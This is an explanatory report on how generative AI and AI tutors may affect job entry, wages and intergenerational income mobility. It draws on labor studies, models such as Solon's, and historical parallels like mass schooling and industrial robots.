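Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They treated a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words that belong mainly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to grow while their relative pay fell, and those that lost simple tasks tended to shrink while their relative pay rose.

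The explanation for the shrinking occupations is less certain. Firms may have needed fewer accounting clerks because each one got more done, an alternative Autor and Thompson acknowledge as plausible. The average wage could also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left, in which case some of the increase did not come from raises.

When machines take over the expert tasks in a job, a poorer child can get the job with less training but earns less in it. Automating the simple tasks instead raises the job's pay but limits it to people with the training, so unequal instruction matters more.

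### Education and ability in the computer revolution

The spread of computers is the closest precedent for AI, and it seems to have raised the reward for education while lowering the reward for cognitive ability. *Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study by three of its authors that used a British survey with data on education and cognitive ability. The study compared white people born in the UK in 1940–54, who worked mostly before computers became common, with those born in 1955–69 and 1970–84.

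College graduates became more productive relative to high school graduates of similar ability. But among people with the same education, the most able third lost some of their advantage over the least able third, especially among graduates whose jobs required thinking rather than routine work. Lifetime earnings rose substantially for low-ability graduates and fell slightly for other graduates.

If AI has similar effects, closing the gap in test scores could affect incomes less than closing the gap in degrees. Families that get a weak student through college would benefit most. If richer families are better at doing this, pay differences by ability could narrow while pay differences by family background widen.

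However, the precedent is a weak guide. Bigoni and colleagues point out that the data come from one country and that much else changed over those decades. For example, British universities expanded greatly, so a degree did not mean the same thing for each generation. Other research finds that wage inequality rose among people with the same education. AI may also affect different people than earlier technology did. Earlier technology mostly replaced the work of people with low or middling education, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), whereas generative AI can do some tasks that used to require years of study.

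Bigoni and colleagues also argue that schools should test students with AI rather than without it, because employers care about what workers can do with the tools they will have. If employers paid only for performance with AI, the losses of retained skill in the Turkish and Chinese studies would matter less for income. But employers also want people who know when to question AI, as Bigoni and colleagues say. The Kenyan experiment suggests that performance with AI may still depend on what people know without it.

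### Fewer first jobs

People can't earn money from a skill if nobody hires them. Experiments that test people on a fixed task can't measure hiring decisions, but other evidence suggests that employers now need fewer junior workers.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés to track employment at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. About 10,400 firms had done so by March 2025. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. Adopters mainly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more, and tasks that AI can do became less common in their advertisements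 for junior jobs.

A firm can need fewer juniors even if AI helps them more than seniors with every task they share. Suppose a law firm has 10 juniors. AI takes over 40% of their work, which leaves enough for 6. It also makes juniors 25% faster at the rest, so 4.8 of them can do it. AI also lets juniors take on some work that seniors used to do, enough to employ one more. The firm now needs 5.8 juniors for the same amount of business.

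Hosseini and Lichtinger found clear signs of the first effect in job advertisements but little sign of the last. The firm in the example would need over 70% more business to keep all its juniors. But lower costs can bring in more business. When cash machines spread in the 1970s and 1980s, American banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, although online banking later reduced the number of tellers.

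Junior jobs began to decline within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those expectations were too high, some of the decline may be temporary.

More recent data suggest that young workers' employment has continued to fall behind in at least some occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed payroll records through June 2026 from a fixed set of American firms with 3.5 to 5 million workers. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with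 a shortfall of 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, so the records show no general loss of jobs. The change came through hiring, as it did at the firms with AI integrators. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to have AI do a task for them, and not where they mostly use it as an aid. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, although the records omit bonuses and shares. So far, the young people who lose income seem to be mainly those who aren't hired.

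### How much of the decline AI explains

The gap between demand for junior and senior workers may have opened before ChatGPT existed. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that in occupations exposed to AI, advertisements for junior jobs began to fall behind those for senior jobs in 2021–22, with no break when ChatGPT appeared. Differences in how well the occupations suited remote work accounted for the change that would look like an effect of ChatGPT in a simple before-and-after comparison. Remote work could hurt beginners because they are harder to train at a distance.

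Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then lost ground. But by November 2022, young workers in these occupations had only returned to their relative position of 2018–19. They have since fallen about 17 percentage points below it, which a fading boom would not explain. In the payroll records, accounting for remote work only reduced the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 points to 15. The two studies may disagree partly because one counts job advertisements and the other counts people on the payroll.

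Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, reducing the 18-point gap to 9 points and leaving it only weakly significant. Which figure is better depends on why occupations with many graduates are struggling. The 9-point figure understates AI's effect if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, but the 18-point figure overstates it if the cause is something else, such as schooling that young graduates missed during the pandemic.

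The payroll firms also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the firms' records but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

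A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar pattern, because it hurts people who have not started work more than those who already have jobs. Exposed occupations take in more of their beginners after college, at 22 or later, so a slowdown would strongly affect this age group in those occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which suggests that a slowdown is not the full explanation.

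Comparing firms avoids some of these problems, but firms that adopt AI are larger and may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked for several, including rising interest rates, and still found the decline. Their 9% is a difference between adopters and other firms. It doesn't estimate jobs lost nationally, because a junior whom an adopter turns away may find work at another firm.

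Results from other countries vary. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, and a Danish study that found no effect on earnings or hours despite rapid adoption. There is good evidence that young Americans are struggling to enter exposed office jobs, but AI could explain anywhere from a small part of that difficulty to most of it.

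### What beginners learn at work

Losing first jobs could also reduce what the next generation learns. A junior banker who checks documents sees which anomalies a senior colleague takes seriously. Economists call this kind of judgment, which is hard to write down, tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a model in which people acquire it only by working beside an expert. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow against what they will learn, so they accept low wages to work for the best experts. They later become as skilled as the expert who trained them, and the better ones train beginners of their own.

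When machines take over entry-level tasks, output rises immediately because the machines do them better. But each expert then needs fewer beginners. Some beginners who would have worked for the best experts go to weaker ones, learn less, and have less to teach later. This slows growth even if every beginner still finds a job.

In the model, output is eventually multiplied in each generation by

n^θ,

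where n is the number of beginners per expert and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. For illustration, Ide sets θ at 0.5 and lets automation reduce n from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth per generation then falls from about 30% to 10%. With Ide's other numbers, automation raises output by 68% at first. The advantage shrinks to 41% after one generation and 19% after two, vanishes after three, and becomes a loss of 16% after four. These figures show how the mechanism works and are not a forecast.

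The slowdown need not happen. If AI saves experts enough time to run more projects, they may take on more beginners in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing also does no harm to beginners' learning. AI could even pass on some tacit knowledge directly, as it may have done for the customer support agents who stayed fast during outages. The basic version of the model excludes this possibility because it assumes that people learn only from other people.

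Direct evidence that AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors is anecdotal so far, mostly reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The evidence that a first job has lasting effects is better. Ide cites research showing that economists who enter a weak academic job market start at lower-ranked institutions and remain less productive as researchers. In Spain, young people who happened to have better access to large employers for their first job earned more for years afterwards.

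### Easier entry to better-paid work

AI might also let people enter occupations that used to require more training. For example, its guidance could help nurse practitioners with parts of diagnosis that only physicians used to handle. More competition would hold down physicians' pay, while any productivity they gained from AI would raise it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) model the balance between these two effects across the economy in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*.

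With a standard demand curve, the change in an occupation's pay is roughly

[(e − 1) × productivity gain − growth in the number of workers] ÷ e,

where e is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when the wage falls by 1%. The invented figures below follow the pattern that Hosseini and Lichtinger describe:

| Occupations | Productivity gain | Change in workers | Change in pay if e = 1 | Change in pay if e = 2 | Change in pay if e = 4 |
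| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-paid | 4% | −6% | +6% | +5% | +4.5% |
| Upper-middle | 16% | +20% | −20% | −2% | +7% |
| Best-paid | 24% | +4% | −4% | +10% | +17% |

Low-paid workers become only slightly more productive, but their pay rises because some move up to better jobs and those who stay become scarcer. Upper-middle occupations attract the most newcomers because many people are almost qualified for them. Few people are close to qualifying for the best-paid occupations, so easier entry adds little competition there.

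The balance therefore depends on how strongly demand responds and on where the productivity gains and the newcomers go. If e is 1, customers buy too little extra for higher productivity to raise pay, and easier entry narrows the gaps. If e is 4, the productivity gains outweigh the effect of easier entry, and pay rises most at the top.

Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate how much AI reduces the time and expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations. Using these ratings, they found that productivity gains outweigh easier entry, so wage inequality between occupations rises overall. A second version of their model accounts for retraining time, which is much shorter from nursing to medicine than from nursing to law. In that version, easier entry on its own reduces wage inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, about 80% of it within nine years. The 9% excludes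 the productivity gains that widen inequality, so it is not a forecast of AI's overall effect.

The ratings are hard to check, and the model assumes that AI creates no new tasks or occupations. But an independent study of job advertisements in 39 countries is consistent with the model's logic. Klein Teeselink and Carey, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that advertised wages rose after ChatGPT's release where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where it lowered it.

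Formal requirements could also keep many people out of occupations that AI makes easier to enter. A paralegal who can draft a contract with AI's help still needs a license to practice law. Cheap instruction should help people most in occupations where employers can test skill directly, and much less where the law requires an expensive degree. Even without such a requirement, someone who has learned the work may not be hired if employers have stopped taking on beginners.

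### Who misses out on a first job

Early earnings strongly influence lifetime income, so the effect on mobility depends on which young people employers stop hiring. Neither the résumé study nor the payroll study compares young people by their parents' income.

The nearest substitute is the prestige of a worker's college. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell more among graduates of mid-tier universities than among graduates of the most and least prestigious ones. This pattern doesn't show a simple gap between rich and poor, and it leaves out people who never went to college. The payroll records add a little about them. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this suggests that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects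 graduates.

These studies also provide no evidence on how internships, referrals or credentials differ by family background, though all three could favor richer families when jobs are scarce. In Ide's model, beginners compete for good mentors by accepting lower wages, but the wage can't go below zero. Parents can in effect go past that limit and pay for a place by covering the rent during an unpaid internship. With more applicants per job, employers may also rely more on degrees to choose among them, which would be least helpful to people who learned the same skills from a free tutor instead of through a degree.

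How much referrals matter depends on which jobs employers cut. Suppose there are 100 first jobs. Employers fill 20 through referrals, and 16 of those go to young people from richer families. They advertise the other 80, which richer and poorer applicants share equally. The richer group then gets 56 jobs and the poorer group 44. If employers cut 20 of the advertised jobs, the richer group loses 18% of its jobs and the poorer group 23%. If they instead cut a fifth of each kind, both groups lose 20%.

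The effect could also go the other way. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates and pay better on average, and young people from richer families are more likely to be graduates. A shortage of first jobs in law or finance may therefore hurt them most, while a poorer child who would never have applied for those jobs loses nothing directly. To test this, researchers would have to link young workers' job records to their parents' incomes, as Chetty and colleagues did with American tax records.

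## How parents' advantage reaches their children's incomes

Besides paying for lessons, well-off parents pass on abilities and habits, choose neighborhoods and schools, and often know someone who is hiring. A cheap AI tutor could replace some of this help, make some of it more effective, and leave the rest unchanged. Economists usually study these channels with a model that Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes published in 1979. *A Model of Intergenerational Mobility Variation over Time and Place* (Solon, 2004) simplified it to a formula with four numbers.

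### A formula for the family link

In Solon's version, every family has one parent and one child. The parent splits lifetime after-tax earnings between consumption and investment in the child's skill, and the government invests in the child as well. The child's income then follows in two steps:

skill = θ × log(parent's investment + public investment) + endowment

log income = constant + p × skill

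θ measures how productive investment is, and p is the price of skill. Because of the logarithm, each extra dollar invested adds less than the one before. The endowment is whatever reaches the child regardless of investment, such as genes, family culture and connections. λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the endowment carries over from parent to child.

The fourth number, γ, measures how much public investment favors poorer children. It is positive if public investment, as a share of the parent's income, falls as that income rises, so spending the same amount on every child counts as favoring poorer children.

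In the long run, the intergenerational elasticity (IGE) is

IGE = [(1 − γ)θp + λ] ÷ [1 + (1 − γ)θpλ].

The term (1 − γ)θp is the advantage children get because richer parents invest more. The denominator is needed because a parent's income only partly predicts the endowment the child will inherit.

An AI tutor could move the elasticity in either direction. The values below are invented:

| | γ | θp | λ | IGE |
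| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tutor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Tutor acts as public investment aimed at poorer children | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Tutor raises the payoff to investment | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

In the third row, every child has access to the tutor. It makes every dollar invested in children more productive, including the dollars that public schools spend. The elasticity rises because more is already invested in richer children, so they gain more from the same increase in productivity.

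The γ of 0.5 in the second row is a strong assumption. If public investment is the same for every child, γ roughly equals that investment divided by the parent's lifetime after-tax income, so $200,000 of investment and an income of $1 million give 0.2. To reach 0.5 without spending more on the average child, a government would have to invest about 15% more in a child whose parent earned 10% less than average. Remedial sessions like those in Tennessee select students by test score, so spending on them varies much less with family income.

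The IGE can also change before anyone's rank does. Suppose employers pay 50% more for skill, raising θp from 0.4 to 0.6. Under Solon's equations, the IGE is then 0.73 in the first generation, above its long-run value of 0.62, because incomes have spread out while ranks have not changed. Children's ranks become more closely tied to their parents' ranks only in later generations, when the richer parents have more to invest.

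### When money is not the obstacle

Solon's model leaves out a good deal. In it, parents can't borrow against their child's future earnings or leave the child money. Each family has one parent, so the model can't show the effect of educated people marrying each other. It assumes that every parent adds something to what the government invests in the child, and its formula no longer holds if poor parents add nothing. It also assumes that wages don't change when more people acquire a skill.

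For AI tutors, the model's most important omission is that some parents are better than others at turning money into skill. Nybom and colleagues extend the model so that educated parents get more from what they invest. Suppose a 1% increase in a parent's investment raises the child's income by 0.3%, and a 1% increase in the parent's own skill raises it by another 0.2%. If families can't borrow, the IGE is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If they can all borrow freely, so that no child misses out for lack of money, it is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.29. More than half of the link remains because educated parents still choose to invest more, since they get more from each dollar.

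Experiments with cash also suggest that money is only part of the explanation. Nybom and colleagues cite a study of Swedish lottery winners that found no effect of large prizes on children's health or skills. The American trial Baby's First Years gave 1,000 low-income families either $333 or $20 a month. After four years, the two groups of children did not differ significantly in cognitive skills, behavior or health. Longer-lasting support through American tax credits and food assistance has improved children's results, so money seems to matter for some poor families. But an AI tutor that removes only the cost of lessons may weaken the link between parents' and children's incomes less than Solon's formula implies.

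### When schools replaced mothers' teaching

Mass schooling is the closest historical parallel to free instruction for everyone. *America's Rise in Human Capital Mobility* (Althoff, Brookes Gray and Reichardt, 2025) uses American censuses from 1850 to 1950 to estimate how closely children's skills followed those of both parents. Parents' skills accounted for 65% of the variation in skills among children born in the late 1860s, but 35% among those born in the late 1910s. This is equivalent to a fall in the correlation from about 0.81 to 0.59.

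Nearly all the change came from mothers. Before schools were widespread, mothers did most of the teaching, so a child's education depended heavily on what the mother knew. Among children born in the 1870s, mothers' skills accounted for almost 40% of the variation where very few children attended school and about 20% where nearly all did. Fathers' skills mattered less, and how much they mattered had no clear relationship with school attendance.

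States introduced compulsory schooling at different times, so Althoff and colleagues could test whether schools caused the change. Mobility in skills rose where the laws brought more children into school. Black Americans' mobility also surged after emancipation, when many children gained access to schooling for the first time, and then fell as Southern states restricted that access.

Parents' influence on their children's incomes fell less than their influence on skills. Parents' incomes and skills together accounted for 20% of the variation in household income among children born in the 1870s and 13% among those born around 1920. Both sets of figures are rough. The censuses recorded only whether people could read and write, so Althoff and colleagues inferred skill ranks statistically, and they estimated income from occupation. Literacy also captures only basic skills, and parents' influence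 on more advanced skills may have fallen less.

Nybom and colleagues explain when public education should have this effect. In their model, schooling that raises every child's skill by the same percentage leaves the family link unchanged. Schooling weakens the link if it replaces something that richer or better-educated parents provide, and strengthens it if those parents make better use of the schooling.

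The effect of daycare in Norway seems to have depended on the care it replaced. When the government expanded daycare from the mid-1970s, children from poorer families later earned more, because daycare was better than the informal care it replaced. Children from richer families later earned less, apparently because their previous care had been better, and this was part of the reason the link between parents' and children's earnings weakened.

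How schools sort children also matters. In the 1970s, Finland raised the age at which it separated pupils into different schools from 11 to 15, and the intergenerational income elasticity for men fell from 0.30 to 0.23. In contrast, studies of longer compulsory schooling in France and West Germany found no measurable effect on earnings.

An AI tutor that answers questions a parent can't would substitute for one advantage of having educated parents, as schools did. But schools also brought a teacher, a fixed timetable and eventually a law requiring attendance, none of which comes with a free tutor at home.

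### Parents who supervise the tutor

If an AI tutor works well only when someone supervises it, free access may strengthen parents' influence. Wei and Zhou develop this idea in *Economics of Skill Formation under Generative AI* (2026), which presents a theory of how children learn. In the theory, a child decides how much effort to put in, how much work to hand to AI and how carefully to check the result. They call AI use active if it supports the child's own thinking and passive if it replaces that thinking.

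The boundary between the two depends on the child's effort and on what Wei and Zhou call governance, roughly the rules and supervision around the child's use of AI. In a simple version,

limit on helpful AI use = governance × effort.

Suppose two children each work for an hour and have AI do what would have been another half hour of work. In one family, a parent asks the child to attempt each problem first and explain the answer afterwards, so governance is 0.8 and the limit is 0.8 hours. The half hour is within that limit, so the AI is acting as a tutor. In the other family, nobody checks, so governance is 0.3 and the child is outsourcing, because the half hour exceeds the limit of 0.3 hours.

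In the theory, passive use harms a child in two ways. The child doesn't build the discipline that comes from working through a problem, and also misses knowledge that later lessons depend on. A child who skips fractions will struggle with ratios and then with algebra. Wei and Zhou find that the missed knowledge usually does more harm than the lost discipline, and that both harms are greatest at young ages, when habits are still forming and most of the curriculum lies ahead. But some of the age difference comes from their discounting of the future, which makes harm at 16 count for less than equal harm at 6.

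They also conclude that better AI requires more governance, because a stronger model can do more of the child's thinking. Below a certain level of governance, access to AI makes a child worse off, and that level rises as models improve. Results therefore differ more between families, even if every child has the same model.

These conclusions follow from the theory's assumptions rather than from data on children. The claim that the same amount of passive use does far more harm at 6 than at 16 depends on how quickly habits form and how strongly later lessons build on earlier ones. Still, the theory fits the results of the Romanian voucher program, in which grades fell less in homes where parents had rules about homework, and it may explain why some pupils in the Chinese county kept working while others didn't.

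A teacher can supervise a child's use of AI in place of a parent, or software can require the child to attempt a problem before it gives help, which Wei and Zhou call a first-attempt rule. This rule does little for a child who can open a different chatbot, so families without an adult at home in the evening would probably depend on supervised time at school.

### What families buy next

Richer families may also respond to free instruction by buying something better. In *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, Lucas (2001) proposed a theory of this kind, in which family background influences who completes a level of education when many children don't. Once almost everyone completes it, background influences which kind of education they get at that level. Lucas and Byrne (2017), in *Effectively Maintained Inequality in Education*, describe these as differences in the quantity and quality of education,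 such as years in school and the program a student follows.

Having a tutor is an advantage when few other children have one. If every child has an AI tutor, the advantage may shift to those who also have a human tutor, a smaller class, a selective school, or an adviser who knows how to write a college application. The gap in results might therefore remain even though the gap in tutoring would close.

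Solon's model predicts the opposite, that parents spend less on a child's skill when the government spends more. If parents care equally about their own consumption and the child's income, and θp is 0.4, they cut their investment by about $710 for every extra $1,000 of public investment. The model has only one kind of investment, so parents can only buy the child more of what the government already provides.

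Actual families have more choices. In Bangladesh, information about educational technology led more households to hire private tutors. As Nybom and colleagues note, houses cost more near good public schools, so families pay for an advantage even where schooling is free. Both findings suggest that when AI tutoring is universal, some parents will spend the savings on other help for their children, though neither shows this directly.

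Lucas has urged caution about reforms that only expand educational resources, saying that "it won't help" if inequality is embedded, according to Teachers College's *Understanding inequality*. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because mass schooling made literacy depend less on parents, even though better-off families could still secure better programs and schools. An AI tutor could similarly help many poorer children reach a basic standard in math without changing who gets into the most selective colleges.

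### When admission depends on rank

Selective colleges have a fixed number of places in any one year. If every applicant learns more, the score needed for admission rises and the same people get in.

Suppose 500 richer and 500 poorer students compete for 100 places, which go to the highest scorers. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the richer group's average is 0.8 higher.

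| Effect of the tutor | Gap after tutoring, in SD | Places for richer students | Places for poorer students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tutor | 0.8 | 81 | 19 |
| Both groups gain 0.2 SD | 0.8 | 81 | 19 |
| Poorer students gain 0.1 SD more | 0.7 | 78 | 22 |
| Richer students gain 0.1 SD more | 0.9 | 84 | 16 |

A gain of 0.2 SD for everyone would be large by the standards of education research, but it wouldn't change who gets a place. If poorer students gained 0.1 SD more than richer ones, they would get only three more places in every hundred.

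Elite admission can be very unequal even when it depends on grades alone, as it does in Norway. Norway's elite programs charge little or no tuition and don't favor the children of former students, but Nybom and colleagues report that they have seven students from the richest fifth of families for every one from the poorest fifth. In the United States, students from the richest fifth are 23 times as likely as those from the poorest fifth to attend one of the most selective private colleges. The two countries' elite institutions aren't directly comparable, but the gap in Norway shows that tuition and admission preferences don't fully explain unequal access.

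Parents' advantage also reaches children through their classmates. Norwegian students who attend high school with children of elite-educated parents are more likely to enter elite programs themselves, partly because they learn about the programs and start to see them as possible. Students from less advantaged families have fewer such classmates and also gain less from them. An AI tutor could explain how to apply, but it is less likely to make an unfamiliar career feel normal.

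A student's rank against others limits the value of learning only where places are scarce, and governments can add places. A student who just misses a selective program has still learned more math with the tutor, and may earn more because of it. But where a few programs lead to the best-paid jobs, the tutor's effect on mobility depends mainly on whether poorer students gain more from it than richer ones.

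### Jobs through parents

Family background still matters after education ends. In Canada, about 40% of sons had worked for one of their father's employers by their early thirties, according to research that Nybom and colleagues review. Among sons of fathers in the top 1% of earners, the figure was almost 70%.

Sons may share their fathers' interests or live near the same factory, so these figures don't show that fathers got them the jobs. A Swedish study provides stronger evidence that parents help. Graduates were more likely than their classmates to start work at a particular workplace if a parent worked there. The effect was larger for young people with little education and in years of high unemployment, so connections could become more important if AI makes first jobs scarce.

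Whether connections widen the gap between rich and poor is less clear. In the United States, people with high-earning parents are more likely to work for a parent's employer, and their starting pay rises more when they do. Mobility would be higher if nobody found work this way. But another study found that hiring through parents' former co-workers reduced inequality between groups, because the disadvantaged group relied more on such contacts.

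Children from richer families also tend to work for firms that pay everyone better. Differences between firms account for about 23% of the IGE in Israel and about 30% of the persistence of earnings in Sweden. Roughly half of this is because better-paying firms hire more skilled people. The other half, about 12% of the IGE in Israel and 15% of the persistence in Sweden, would probably remain even if an AI tutor gave children from rich and poor families equal skills. Nybom and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know why richer children get into these firms more easily.

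### When technology changes the parents' jobs

AI can also affect children by changing what their parents earn. In *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change*, Heyman and Olsson (2022) studied Swedish parents whose industries adopted industrial robots in the 1990s and early 2000s. They measured the earnings of these parents' children, who were 7 to 15 in 1990, in 2015–2019, when most were in their thirties or early forties.

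Heyman and Olsson compared parents in industries that added many robots with parents in industries that added few, matching them on earnings, age, sex and education, and on the size and average pay of their employer. They also separated occupations whose tasks resembled those in robot patents, such as operating industrial trucks, from occupations with few such tasks.

In the exposed occupations, the link between parents' and children's earnings ranks was about 25% stronger in industries that adopted more robots, rising from 0.117 to 0.147. Both numbers are well below the American slope of 0.34, partly because they compare each parent's own earnings with each child's and include mothers and daughters. Children whose parents were in the bottom quarter of earners became 2.4 percentage points less likely to reach the top quarter. They also had lower grades and were less likely to go to university.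 Heyman and Olsson found no clear harm to children from high-income families.

Robots are a plausible cause. The effect was absent among parents whose jobs robots could not easily take over. It remained when the researchers predicted Swedish robot use from robot use in the same industries abroad, which makes it less likely that a slump in a particular Swedish industry explains the result.

Low-paid parents in the affected jobs had slower earnings growth, took more sick leave, and were more likely to leave the labor force. Heyman and Olsson therefore suggest that financial strain harmed the children. The cash experiments make it doubtful that financial strain was the only cause. Losing work can also bring stress and conflict into a home.

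Berger and Engzell (2022) found a similar pattern across 722 American labor markets. Children had less upward mobility in areas with more robots, especially boys from low-income households.

*Artificial Intelligence and Intergenerational Income Mobility in China* offers weak evidence on the effect of AI itself. It combines family surveys from 2010–2022 with each province's imports of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The link between parents' and children's incomes was stronger where imports were higher. The coefficient measuring that link rose by about 0.01 for each one-unit increase in log imports, or only about 0.02 for a tenfold increase in imports.

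Provinces that import many chips differ from others in ways that could affect mobility, such as the growth of their technology industries. Imports are also a poor measure of AI use, because companies can use chips for other purposes or serve customers in other provinces. The surveys ended in 2022, so they contain almost no evidence about children learning with chatbots.

New technology doesn't always strengthen the link between parents' and children's incomes. Nybom and colleagues cite a study which found that computers in 1990s Germany raised the reward for skill relative to the reward for having well-off parents. Norway's oil boom raised mobility by increasing demand for workers with low and middling skills, which reduced the extra pay for higher education. That fits Solon's formula, in which the elasticity falls when the extra pay for skill falls.

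AI may affect different parents than robots did, because the occupations most exposed to it pay better on average. If AI lowers the pay of lawyers or programmers, their savings and education may protect their children, as seems to have happened in high-income Swedish families. The children of a call center worker who loses a job to AI are more likely to fall behind, as some Swedish children did.

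## How to forecast mobility from this evidence

Children who are twelve in 2026 will turn 30 in 2044, but data on their incomes at that age will come later. In *Changing Opportunity*, Chetty, Dobbie and colleagues (2024) reported incomes at age 27 for Americans born in 1992, five years after they reached that age. With the same delay, these children's incomes at 30 would appear around 2049. Their incomes at 27 would appear three years sooner but would miss more of the advantage of those from richer families, whose pay grows faster.

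Nobody will still be using the AI tutors of 2026 by the time their effect on mobility can be measured. Anyone who wants to act before then has to forecast that effect from earlier evidence, such as test scores and first jobs.

### From test scores to earnings

The simplest forecast multiplies three numbers:

change in earnings gap = difference in effect between groups × share that persists × earnings per SD of test scores.

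Suppose a year with an AI tutor raises poorer children's scores by 0.10 SD more than richer children's. If half of that difference lasts, and each SD adds 12% to earnings, poorer children's earnings rise by 0.6% relative to richer children's (0.10 × 0.5 × 12%). If richer children gain 0.10 SD more instead, their earnings rise by 0.6% relative to poorer children's, which widens the gap.

The 0.10 SD figure is an assumption, because few trials of AI tutors compare children by family income and those that do give imprecise estimates. The other two values come from research on earlier programs.

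The estimate of how much of an effect persists comes from *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025), which analyzed 87 randomized trials of programs for children and teenagers. About 46% of an effect remained 6 to 12 months after a program ended. The average effect fell from 0.30 SD at the end of the program to 0.21 SD after 6 to 12 months and 0.07 SD after one to two years, though fewer trials had follow-ups that late.

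For a single program, their best forecast of the later effect is 0.46 times the initial effect, plus 0.06 SD. The added 0.06 SD affects the forecast gap between two groups when only one gets a tutor. When both get one, it cancels out, and the forecast difference in later effects is 46% of the initial difference.

It is hard to know in advance which programs will do better than this. Watts and colleagues tried to predict how well effects would persist from features such as the children's age, the program's length and the skills it taught, but these explained very little. Of 199 effects larger than 0.20 SD, only 37 had not shrunk a year later.

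Effects may fade because other children catch up, or because children in a program often can't build on what they learned once it ends. *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, an analysis of 42 studies, supports the second explanation. A tutor that stays with a child for years might avoid this problem, but trials of AI tutors have been too short to test this.

Some fade-out is also an artifact of how scores are scaled. As Bond and Lang point out, researchers usually rescale each year's scores to an SD of one, although the true spread probably grows as children get older. A 5-point lead is 0.25 SD when the SD is 20 points and 0.20 SD when it is 25, even though the child is still 5 points ahead.

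The 12% comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013), which linked school and tax records for about a million children from a large American school district. Children who scored one standard deviation higher earned 36% more at age 28. Among children with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, the difference was 12%. The lower figure is better for forecasting the effect of a tutor, because a tutor changes a child's score but not the child's family.

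The same study found that a teacher one SD better than average raised test scores by 0.10 to 0.16 SD and later earnings by 1.3%, which is an earnings gain of roughly 10% per SD of test scores. The percentage gain in earnings was about the same for richer and poorer children. But *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2014) repeated the analysis with new data and found that the link between teachers and later outcomes depended heavily on the controls used.

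A lower estimate of the earnings gain per SD may suit a tutor that everyone gets. Doty, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Changes in State Test Scores Imply for Later Life Outcomes?*, used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test of about 125,000 American students. Between 1990 and 2019, eighth graders' math scores rose by more than 0.9 SD in North Carolina but only about 0.1 SD in Iowa. Students later earned about 8% more for each SD that scores rose in their state. A later version, *What do changes in state NAEP scores imply for birth cohorts’ later life outcomes?*, gives 6% to 8%. These gains went to whole generations of students, who then competed with one another for jobs. At 8% per SD, the example's 0.6% becomes 0.4%.

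### What changes the answer

Multiplying by both one half and 12% may count fade-out twice. In the study of teachers, effects on test scores faded quickly, yet earnings at 28 rose about as much as the original gain in scores would predict. If the same is true of AI tutors, the forecast is 1.2% rather than 0.6%. But good teachers may also teach habits that tests don't measure, and it is unclear whether software does.

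The table shows how the answer depends on this and other assumptions. The ten-year cases assume a new difference of 0.10 SD every year and include only the difference that remains a year after the tutoring ends.

| Case | Difference that counts for pay, in SD | Earnings per SD | Change in earnings gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year, half lasts | 0.05 | 12% | 0.6% |
| One year, pay reflects the full initial gain | 0.10 | 12% | 1.2% |
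| One year, half lasts, skill pays less | 0.05 | 6% | 0.3% |
| One year, half lasts, skill pays more | 0.05 | 18% | 0.9% |
| Ten years, what remains halves every year | 0.10 | 12% | 1.2% |
| Ten years, half of each year's gain lasts for good | 0.50 | 12% | 6% |
| Ten years, nothing fades | 1.00 | 12% | 12% |

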